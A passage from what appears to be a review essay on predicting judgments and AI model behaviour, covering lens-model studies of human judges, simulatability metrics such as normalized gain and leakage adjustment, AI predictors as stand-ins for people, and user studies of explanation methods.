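| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
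| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but on the whole they did no better than models with random weights, and models with equal weights beat both. The judges' sense of how much each cue matters therefore added little or nothing. The judges did know which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but the random models were built with that information too. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a forecaster mainly needs to choose the right variables and add them up.

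The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying size, eccentricity and grayness together in pairs and adding the products. No weighted sum could match that rule exactly, so it is striking that simply adding the three dimensions came very close. The admissions figures are weaker evidence, because Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with later faculty ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. In a more recent test in hiring, *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) also found that random weights, applied consistently, reliably outperformed expert judgments in three data sets with a total of 847 people.

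Dawes also reports a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors coded features of biopsies and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the 193 patients survived. A formula using the features they had coded did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful information but failed to combine it into an accurate rating.

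Equal weights do well partly because moderate errors in weighting make little difference. Suppose the ideal formula is X + 2Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale. Using X + Y instead gives Y half the relative weight it should have, but the two sums still correlate at 3/√10, or about 0.95. A weighted sum is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × Re. Since G is about 0.95 here, the equal-weight formula keeps about 95 percent of the ideal formula's accuracy. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as overlapping tests often do, it keeps about 98 percent. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum, because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from the best ones.

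The other reason is that nobody knows the ideal weights. Researchers estimate them from a limited sample, so the estimates partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The table fits this rule fairly well. Fitted weights did clearly better on Goldberg's data, which had 78 patients per cue, while equal weights did slightly better on the grade data, which had nine students per cue.

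Equal weights can fail in several ways:

- If the direction of a cue is unknown or wrong, adding it makes the forecast worse.
- If the cues are on different scales, the one with the largest numbers dominates. Adding a grade average of 3.3 to a test score of 750 is almost the same as ignoring the grades.
- If the cues are negatively correlated, the maximum is no longer so flat. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, but only 0.50 when X and Y have a correlation of −0.5.
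- If one cue matters and the others don't, equal weights bury it. With ten uncorrelated cues of which only one is relevant, G drops to 1/√10, or about 0.32.
- If a cue counts in favor of an outcome in some cases and against it in others, no fixed weight will be right for both.

The last two are the most worrying for anyone trying to predict an AI system's behavior. A language model that reaches opposite verdicts on two heart patients because of their age may be treating age as decisive, or it may be using age only in combination with something else.

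### How much bootstrapping gains

Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and their models 72 percent. Goldberg reanalyzed the data after correcting for the skewed distributions of some ratios, and this reversed the result, with 72 percent of the models beating their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly and did better than most of the officers.

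*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published 2008 version counts 249 tasks.) The average judge scored 0.55, with a G of 0.81, an Re of 0.79 and an Rs of 0.80. Models of the judges would have scored 0.64 on average. That figure is G × Re calculated from the same cases, so it probably slightly overstates how well the models would do.

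The model's advantage over the person it copied was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts, so a model of an expert may be no better than the expert. Experts also had a much higher C (0.17 against 0.03), which suggests that they used valid information that the researchers had left out of the weighted sums. Only 27 tasks involved experts, and those tasks differed in other ways too, but the result still limits how far we can generalize from student volunteers.

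*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covered 31 studies with 49 tasks and excluded any in which judges received feedback. Judges scored 0.39 and their models 0.46. After corrections for flaws such as measurement error, these scores rose to 0.45 and 0.62. The headline gain of 0.23 is too large because it compares the models' corrected score with the judges' uncorrected one. The difference between the two corrected scores is 0.17, and even that may overstate what an organization would gain in practice, where nobody can correct the measurements. The uncorrected gain of 0.07 is closer to Karelaia and Hogarth's. It was 0.12 in education and 0.01 in medicine, and in business the models did slightly worse than the judges.

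### When intuition can be trusted

Some experts do have remarkable intuitions. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first say how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines what separates such cases from the failures that Meehl documented. Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors of judgment. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

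Both accepted that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a stored memory that supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback. The nurses met both conditions. Someone choosing stocks lacks valid cues, because the price already reflects any public information that would help. An environment can be regular and still uncertain, as in poker, where a good player still loses many hands.

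People can feel sure of their judgments and still be wrong when these conditions are missing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling persisted. People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

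People who predict an AI system's behavior have an unusually good chance to practice, because they can make and check hundreds of guesses a day. A fixed language model also tends to give the same answer when someone repeats a question. Intuition needs more than this, because a user has to predict answers to new questions from features they can see. Skill may also be uneven. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert in some parts of their job and not in others, and a user who can predict a chatbot's arithmetic may be very bad at predicting which requests it will refuse.

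Such feedback may teach little, as Goldberg's 1965 study suggested. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges improved over a series of trials, but found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment contributed to the improvement. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help, raising the product of G and Rs by roughly 0.1 in their regressions, although its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

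The larger problem is that the regularities may last only until the next version of the model, whereas infants show the same signs of infection from one year to the next. A new version may change the weights that determine the outputs while an experienced user goes on applying the old ones, in which case the user's Rs stays high and G falls. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau which found that experts do better when the things they judge are static. Users might not notice the change, since confidence depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. This argument is an inference from the two conditions, and some of a model's habits may well survive an update. Researchers could measure how many do by asking experienced users to predict the behavior of both the old version and the new one.

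### What an explanation could improve

The lens equation also applies to a reader who predicts a language model's answers. The outcome is the model's answer, and the cues are features of the question and anything the reader can use from the explanation.

An explanation could most directly improve G, the reader's knowledge of the cues. A feature attribution that lists age and chest pain with a weight for each resembles the task information that helped judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. It could also leave readers fewer cues to consider, which may matter because G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in simpler ones. But a misleading explanation can lower G. The explanation about the BLT in Casablanca directed readers to the scarcity of pork, which did not determine GPT-4's answer to the next question.

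Improving Rs is harder, because a reader who knows the right weights may still apply them differently to the fortieth question than to the first. A new explanation for each case could even make readers less consistent, by drawing their attention to age in one case and blood pressure in the next. A short general rule that readers can apply to every question seems more likely to help.

How much a judge would gain from better knowledge of the weights or from greater consistency depends on the task. With the average values from Karelaia and Hogarth and no contribution from C, a judge would score 0.51. Perfect knowledge of the weights would raise this to 0.63 and perfect consistency would raise it to 0.64, so the two matter about equally. Goldberg's clinicians would have gained more from perfect weights, which would have raised their score from 0.28 to about 0.40. Their models, which were perfectly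 consistent, scored only 0.31.

An explanation in prose could also raise C by describing a rule that no weighted sum contains, such as that the model uses chest pain only for patients over 60. C is the only term that a list of weights cannot improve, and it is the term that gave Goldberg's clinicians an advantage over the models of their own judgments.

Simulatability experiments usually report only accuracy or r, the correlation between readers' guesses and the target model's answers. When an explanation fails to improve these scores, readers may not have learned which cues matter, or they may have learned the cues but used them inconsistently. Researchers could separate these possibilities by coding the features of each question, then fitting one weighted sum of those features to the model's answers and another to each reader's guesses, with and without explanations. If explanations raised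 G, the correlation between the two sums' predictions, but lowered Rs, the correlation between a reader's guesses and the sum fitted to them, then readers would have learned something from the explanations but failed to apply it consistently.

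## What a prediction score measures

A reader can also score well without having learned anything about the target model. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 90 percent of them right. Someone who has never seen the classifier but judges every review correctly will match its output 90 percent of the time, while predicting none of its mistakes.

We can write the score as

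Score = a × A + (1 − a) × B

where a is the share of test items that the target model gets right, A is the predictor's accuracy on those items, and B is the predictor's accuracy on the items that the model gets wrong. The person in the example has an A of 1 and a B of 0, so the score is simply a. On a balanced sample, which contains as many wrong outputs as right ones, it falls to 50 percent. A second person who also foresees half of the classifier's mistakes would score 95 percent on the ordinary sample and 75 percent on the balanced one. Balancing widens the gap between the two people from 5 points to 25. It also makes mistakes far more common than they are in normal use, so it would help if researchers reported A and B separately.

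### Gain and its ceiling

A balanced sample still doesn't show whether an explanation helped. For that, researchers measure accuracy with and without the explanation and subtract, which gives the simulatability gain. Mayne and colleagues also divide by the room for improvement:

Normalized gain = (with − without) / (1 − without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10. The normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which means the explanations eliminated a third of the errors.

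The formula assumes a perfect score is possible, which it isn't when the target model answers the same question inconsistently. Suppose the model gives its most common answer to each question 90 percent of the time. Nobody can then expect to score above 0.90, so 0.90 should replace the 1 in the formula. The normalized gain becomes 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, which means the explanations account for half of the achievable improvement.

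With this correction, Qwen3-32B and gemma-3-27B differ. Explanations eliminated roughly 35 percent of errors for each model, but that was 46 percent of the achievable improvement for Qwen and only 38 percent for Gemma, which is more consistent. Estimating the ceiling takes many runs, because a model looks more consistent than it is when there are only a few. If a model is equally likely to say yes or no, the true ceiling is 50 percent, but in ten runs its more frequent answer will come up about 62 percent of the time on average.

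Normalizing also magnifies small changes when the baseline is high. A rise in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 is a normalized gain of 0.40, but on a 200-question test it means only four more correct answers. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is a normalized gain of −1. Readers need both accuracies to interpret a normalized gain.

Some studies have no baseline. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, annotators who read the explanations correctly predicted about 80 percent of the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, but the researchers didn't measure how many they would have predicted without the explanations. They did show that annotators followed the explanations, because accuracy fell from 83 to 38 percent when the model had to defend the answer it had rejected. This shows that a bad explanation can hurt predictions, but without a baseline we can't tell whether the normal ones helped.

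### Leakage

An explanation can raise accuracy by giving away the answer. In an example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a model had to say what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chose "exhaustion" over "passing out" and "death", and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A predictor could name the model's choice from this explanation without reading the question.

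To control for such leakage, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, to act as the predictor. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the explanation, so that T5 learned to work from either one alone. It then predicted each output three times: from the question, from the explanation, and from both. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, the item counted as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score, or LAS, gives the two groups of items equal weight:

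LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. Those 900 raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.98, and the other 100 lower it from 0.60 to 0.50. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 0.28 − 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.24, but the LAS is only (0.28 − 0.10)/2, or 0.09. The difference can be larger in practice. With explanations from one system that Hase and colleagues tested, T5 predicted 94 percent of the outputs correctly, but the LAS was about −16 percentage points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead T5.

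A good reason for an answer usually points to the answer, so leaking isn't necessarily a fault. By T5's estimate, human-written explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on another. On the second dataset, the 3 percent of items that didn't leak therefore determine half of the score. Some items also count as leaking only because T5 guessed correctly. The adjustment is useful for detecting a score that rests mostly on leakage, but it gives an unstable estimate of how much the explanations really helped.

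Counterfactual simulation avoids most of this difficulty, but someone then has to choose the new questions.

### The choice of test questions

If the new question is too far from the original, the explanation may not help the reader predict the answer. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the reader must then predict its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If the new question is too close, the model may nearly always repeat its first answer, and a predictor who never expects a change will score well. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain for one model shrank steadily as they altered more details of a case. Across all their target models, the gain averaged 6 percent on moral dilemmas and 43 percent on diabetes cases, so a single figure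 for how well a model explains itself means little without a description of the questions.

Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions to which each explanation was likely to apply, but annotators judged only about 59 percent of the yes-or-no questions predictable. The 80 percent accuracy covers only those questions. A narrow explanation could therefore score well, since most questions would go unscored, so the researchers also measured how varied the predictable questions were. For instance, "Humans do not consume meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". Explanations that applied more widely were neither more nor less accurate as guides to the model's answers. Chen and colleagues recommended that users and developers decide which questions matter for their own application, since no set of questions suits every purpose.

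### Predictors that do the task themselves

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues compared six methods of producing concept-based explanations for a text classifier. The language model GPT-4o-mini predicted the classifier's outputs in 24,560 experimental settings, for about $7 in total. Each setting used 40 of the classifier's outputs, half of them mistakes. Twenty were available as examples, and the other 20 were for the test.

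Some sets of concepts helped more than others, and two methods ranked below giving no explanation. But when GPT-4o-mini could see class names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

Poché and colleagues revisited these results in September 2026 in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. With new classifiers and a different AI predictor, Qwen-3.5-9B, they found a similar ranking of methods. They then tested two other kinds of explanation, feature attributions and prose justifications, and added three more AI predictors. When the predictors could see the class names, concepts typically raised the scores of three of the four by one to three percentage points, and prose justifications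 produced no reliable gain. The fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations than without them.

They suggest this happened because the predictors mostly solved the classification task and paid little attention to the classifier. Film reviews provide the clearest evidence. Given only a description of the task and the class names, every predictor matched the reviews' true labels more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time, which is about what the person who ignores the classifier would score on a balanced sample.

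Other results fit the same account:

- Across all datasets, predictions made with different explanations, or with none, agreed with one another 77 to 90 percent of the time.
- For a classifier choosing among dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Average scores were 0.712 with both.
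- Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.
- Explanations helped most when the task itself was hard, as when the classifier had to distinguish anger from annoyance.

On several datasets, predictors that had seen neither examples nor explanations scored above 0.7. Always giving the true label would score 0.5 on a balanced sample, where half of the classifier's answers are wrong, so these predictors must have matched at least 40 percent of its mistakes. Perhaps some texts are ambiguous, or their official labels are doubtful, and a language model and a classifier tend to read them the same way. When Hase and colleagues answered questions from two other datasets themselves, they agreed with the official labels only about 70 percent of the time. The score without explanations is therefore the right baseline, even when the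 sample is balanced and 50 percent looks like the obvious choice.

The results also don't show whether the predictors ignored useful explanations or the explanations contained little of use. Researchers could test this by building a classifier with a known quirk, such as labeling every review that mentions a sequel as negative, and stating the quirk in the explanation. A predictor that still gave the true labels would be ignoring the explanation.

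Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but makes another one possible. Poché and colleagues demonstrated it with an explanation that contains no information about how the classifier works, such as explaining the class "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This raised scores by only 0.002 on average when the names were visible, but by 0.138 when they were hidden, because it revealed that Class_0 meant surgeon. With names hidden, it beat the best genuine method by 0.022. Some of the benefit that *ConSim* found after hiding the names may therefore have come from decoding the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since a word like "teeth" also reveals which class is "dentist". Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation like theirs in every test with hidden names, and choosing tasks that language models can't already do.

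Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations. But better predictors also need explanations less. Of the five AI predictors Mayne and colleagues used, the weakest improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent with explanations, while the strongest improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent. The normalized gains were 34 and 23 percent, so the gain from explanations depends on the predictor even after normalizing.

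### Can AI predictors stand in for people?

An AI predictor could resemble people by giving similar individual answers, or only in which explanations help it most. Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to test whether the individual answers were similar. Kappa has the same form as normalized gain, since it divides agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance.

| Task of the target model | Two people | Person and GPT-4 | Person and GPT-3 |
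|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it could replace another annotator in that experiment, but people agreed so little on the second task that matching them there was a weak test. The annotators were also judging what an explanation implied, so GPT-4 and a person could agree every time and still both be wrong about what the target model would do.

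Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the only predictor for the second task. It predicted about 92 percent of its own choices and 86 percent of GPT-3.5's, and they concluded that GPT-4's explanations are more precise. Human annotators found a similar difference on the yes-or-no questions, which supports this conclusion. But GPT-4's choices may also have been easier to predict because the predictor was the same model and had the same preferences.

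An earlier test found weaker agreement between people and a model about which items explanations helped with. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* had its first three authors take over T5's role as predictor for 600 items. Their judgments of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation was only 0.29 for whether an explanation helped, hurt or made no difference. Explanations misled T5 on 85 of the items, and misled the human predictor on only 23 of those. People were also better at predicting people's answers, while T5 was better at predicting other models' outputs. T5 is tiny by current standards, so newer models may well agree with people more often. They could still be better at predicting models than people, however, because language models have more in common with each other than with their users.

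AI predictors may be good enough for comparing explanations if they rank them in the same order as people do. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues relied on evidence from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). That paper repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though how closely depended on the model. Poché and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank their own concept methods the same way.

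Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a broader test in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, putting 14 AI models through adapted versions of five human studies. These measured, for example, whether explanations helped people improve a classifier or made them want to watch a recommended film. The models' rank correlation with the human results averaged 0.65, and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures are less impressive than they look, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions correlates positively with the true order half the time and matches it exactly one time in six.

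The study closest to a simulatability test taught people to predict the results of a blood alcohol formula. People got 63.6 percent of new cases right after studying examples that showed what change would alter the result, 61.4 percent after causal explanations, and 59.0 percent with neither. Kenny and colleagues gave the 14 AI models an invented dataset with unnamed features instead, because the models probably knew the formula. For eight of the models, the three conditions ranked in the same order as they had for people. Chance would produce far fewer matches if the models were independent, but models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

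Kenny and colleagues compare an AI predictor to a miscalibrated thermometer, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If the AI's average score for explanation i differs from the human average by an error εᵢ, and the human averages for explanations i and j are μᵢ and μⱼ, then the order is certain to survive when

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

An error that affects both explanations equally cancels out when they are compared, and a large difference between them can remain even when the errors are unequal. But slightly unequal errors could reverse the one-to-three-point gains in the 2026 replication of *ConSim*. Using AI predictors is particularly risky for text classification. Kenny and colleagues left one text classification task out of their main analysis because the AI models did so well without help, and that task used the same collection of biographies as *ConSim*.

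AI predictors are most useful on tasks they can't already do, for eliminating explanations that do much worse than the alternatives. Kenny and colleagues suggest testing the remaining explanations on people. Even a perfect ranking of explanations would not show how many of a model's answers a person can predict, since an explanation that raises an AI predictor's score by ten points might raise a person's by two.

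## Experiments in which people predict classifiers

Before language models could act as predictors, researchers had to recruit people, mostly online workers and students, to test whether explanations helped in predicting a model's behavior. The models being predicted were small by current standards. Explanations often made no measurable difference, and in one series of experiments people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

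### Learning from feedback

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, had 280 online workers predict how a model would answer questions about images. Each worker saw 100 images, the first 50 for practice and the rest as a test, all with the same question, such as "What time is it?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Only some workers learned what the model had done after each practice image.

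| Task | Always making the most common guess | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vicki be right? | 58% | 63% | 76% |
| What will Vicki answer? | 31% | 21% | 51% |

Feedback taught workers which answers Vicki tends to give. Vicki often answers no when asked whether it is raining, regardless of the image, and gives answers like "daytime" when asked for the time. Part of the gain therefore came from learning which answers are common. A worker who learned only the most common answer to the question would score 31 percent, so the other 20 points must come from noticing how the answers varied with the images.

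Explanations did not detectably improve the workers' predictions. The researchers tried a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers unnamed), a map of the words and image regions that Vicki weighted most, and a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that contributed most to an answer. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. They had divided the workers among many conditions, with few in each, so they could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not one as large as the benefit of feedback.

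Goldberg's judges, by contrast, remained much less accurate than a simple formula despite feedback. Vicki was probably easier to learn than psychiatric profiles because its answers followed crude patterns and each worker practiced on a single question.

### Visible and hidden formulas

The most direct way to explain a model is to show all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The target model was a formula for apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side, so it produced a number and not a class. Its simpler version used two features:

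Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and on ordinary apartments the two versions gave the same price after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

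In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price. People who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model best. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Using the eight-feature formula meant multiplying and adding eight numbers, and most people presumably didn't try.

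People who saw the two-feature model's formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's price.

The experiment also included apartments that the model priced badly. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants should have estimated a much lower price, but those who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

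Results were less consistent for a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula valued it at $1,190,000. In both experiments, people who saw a formula estimated the apartment's price less accurately, although their estimates were not significantly closer to or further from the model's prediction. People who had no model did better than those who had one.

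Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why seeing a model's formula might keep people from noticing its mistakes. People busy reading coefficients may overlook an odd combination of rooms. Or they may work out the model's inflated price, enter it as their guess of the model's output, and then stay too close to it when they estimate the real price.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there was a model. Seeing the formula afterwards no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Both reasons could explain this, because participants had already examined each apartment and had their own estimate in front of them. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two reasons by leaving out the guess about the model's output. The harm from seeing the formula returned, at roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so it doesn't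 depend on people first writing down a guess at the model's price.

Half of the people in the fourth experiment also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence that coefficients distract people. The result is consistent with this, but the warning also told people to take the unusual layout into account, which might have helped whatever the original cause was.

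The harm was small, and the evidence for it comes from one formula and one group of laypeople. But it appeared in three of the four experiments, and it affects a task for which people often want transparent models. An apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom resembles a broken-leg case. Someone may correctly predict that the model will give a price of about $1.5 million for it without noticing that the price is absurd.

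### Rules that take longer to follow

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured which kinds of complexity make a visible model hard to use. Their models were decision sets, or collections of if-then rules. Under one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and they ran each experiment in a food version and a medicine version.

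Participants could read the rules the whole time, so the task was close to Lipton's strict test, in which a person works through a model's calculations. They either predicted the model's output, checked a suggested output, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right. The researchers recruited 900 people but analyzed only the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and didn't take unusually long. The results therefore describe people who are reasonably comfortable with logic.

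| What the researchers added | Extra seconds per answer, medicines | Extra seconds per answer, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of a relevant term | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that several rules use. Only its effect was clear in both versions. The effects of extra rules and extra output terms were clear only for medicines, and the effect of repeated terms was not clear in either. (The paper's text attributes the effects of rules and output terms to the food version, but its table shows the opposite.)

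People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a combination had its own name than when each rule spelled the combination out. The researchers had expected names to save time, as abbreviations do, but these names were new to participants, who had to look up what each one meant. Concept-based explanations may also slow down readers who don't already know the concepts.

None of these additions measurably reduced accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and they seem to have slowed down until they got the answer right. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer report on these experiments, says that time limits made people much less accurate in pilot studies, so complexity probably causes errors when people hurry. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions and led to more errors, probably because people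 had to work out the model's output twice.

### Five methods on text and tables

People can't read a neural network the way Lage's participants read rules, so they have to rely on explanations that describe only part of its behavior. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to isolate the effect of such explanations on people's predictions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal facts, such as age and education, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

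They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum, and lists the most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network nearly always produces the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes.
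- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the original outputs. Correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, and students could not skip items. The table shows the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

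| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 63% | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are 8 to 13 points. Only LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) had statistically significant effects. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance, and neither of these would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Hase and Bansal also had no group that repeated the tests without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the material twice.

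All five methods raised average accuracy in the counterfactual test, but four of the five changes in the forward test were close to zero or negative. In the counterfactual test, students could see the explanation next to the case they were predicting. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 earlier explanations, and some complained that this was difficult.

Two reviews show what made an explanation usable. The network labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words. The edited sentence kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a student could infer that the label would stay positive. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six predictions were right, up from three of six. Another review began "A bittersweet film", and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for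 a positive label. The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied and gave no indication of how the network would label it. The label changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions across all methods were right.

### Heatmaps and altered inputs

Studies of image classifiers produced similarly mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 participants predicted how a neural network would classify images. Those who saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for the others. The difference was about half a standard deviation, though only just significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's classification scores made no detectable difference.

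Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Attribution methods helped people understand an AI system to widely varying degrees across three realistic scenarios. The researchers concluded that people need different kinds of information, not just better attribution methods.

Some explanations show how the input would have to change to produce a different output. *GANterfactual* compared these with two attribution methods, LIME and LRP, which highlight the areas of an image that influenced the output. Among 118 people without medical expertise, those who saw altered images described the AI's reasoning correctly more often than those who saw LIME (by 0.66 standard deviations) or LRP (by 0.85), possibly because an altered image also shows what about an area matters.

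### How people reason from attributions

These studies mostly recorded whether people predicted correctly, and could only speculate about how they used the explanations. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied the reasoning itself. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting classifiers that used five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. Some students saw importance scores, which show how much each attribute supported the classifier's decision. Others saw attributions, which also include evidence against the decision and show which class each attribute favored. The students used four strategies:

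- Some picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and recalled earlier wines with similar values. They made no use of the explanation.
- Some did the same with the attributes that the explanation marked as most important for this particular wine.
- Some added up the evidence for each class. With attributions they could simply compare the bars, but with importance scores they first had to work out which class each attribute favored.
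- A few looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the attribute values, which is a misreading of the explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a mathematical model. For strategies that rely on memory, the pull of a remembered case depends on how similar it is to the new one and how recently the person saw it:

S = e^(−αd) / √t

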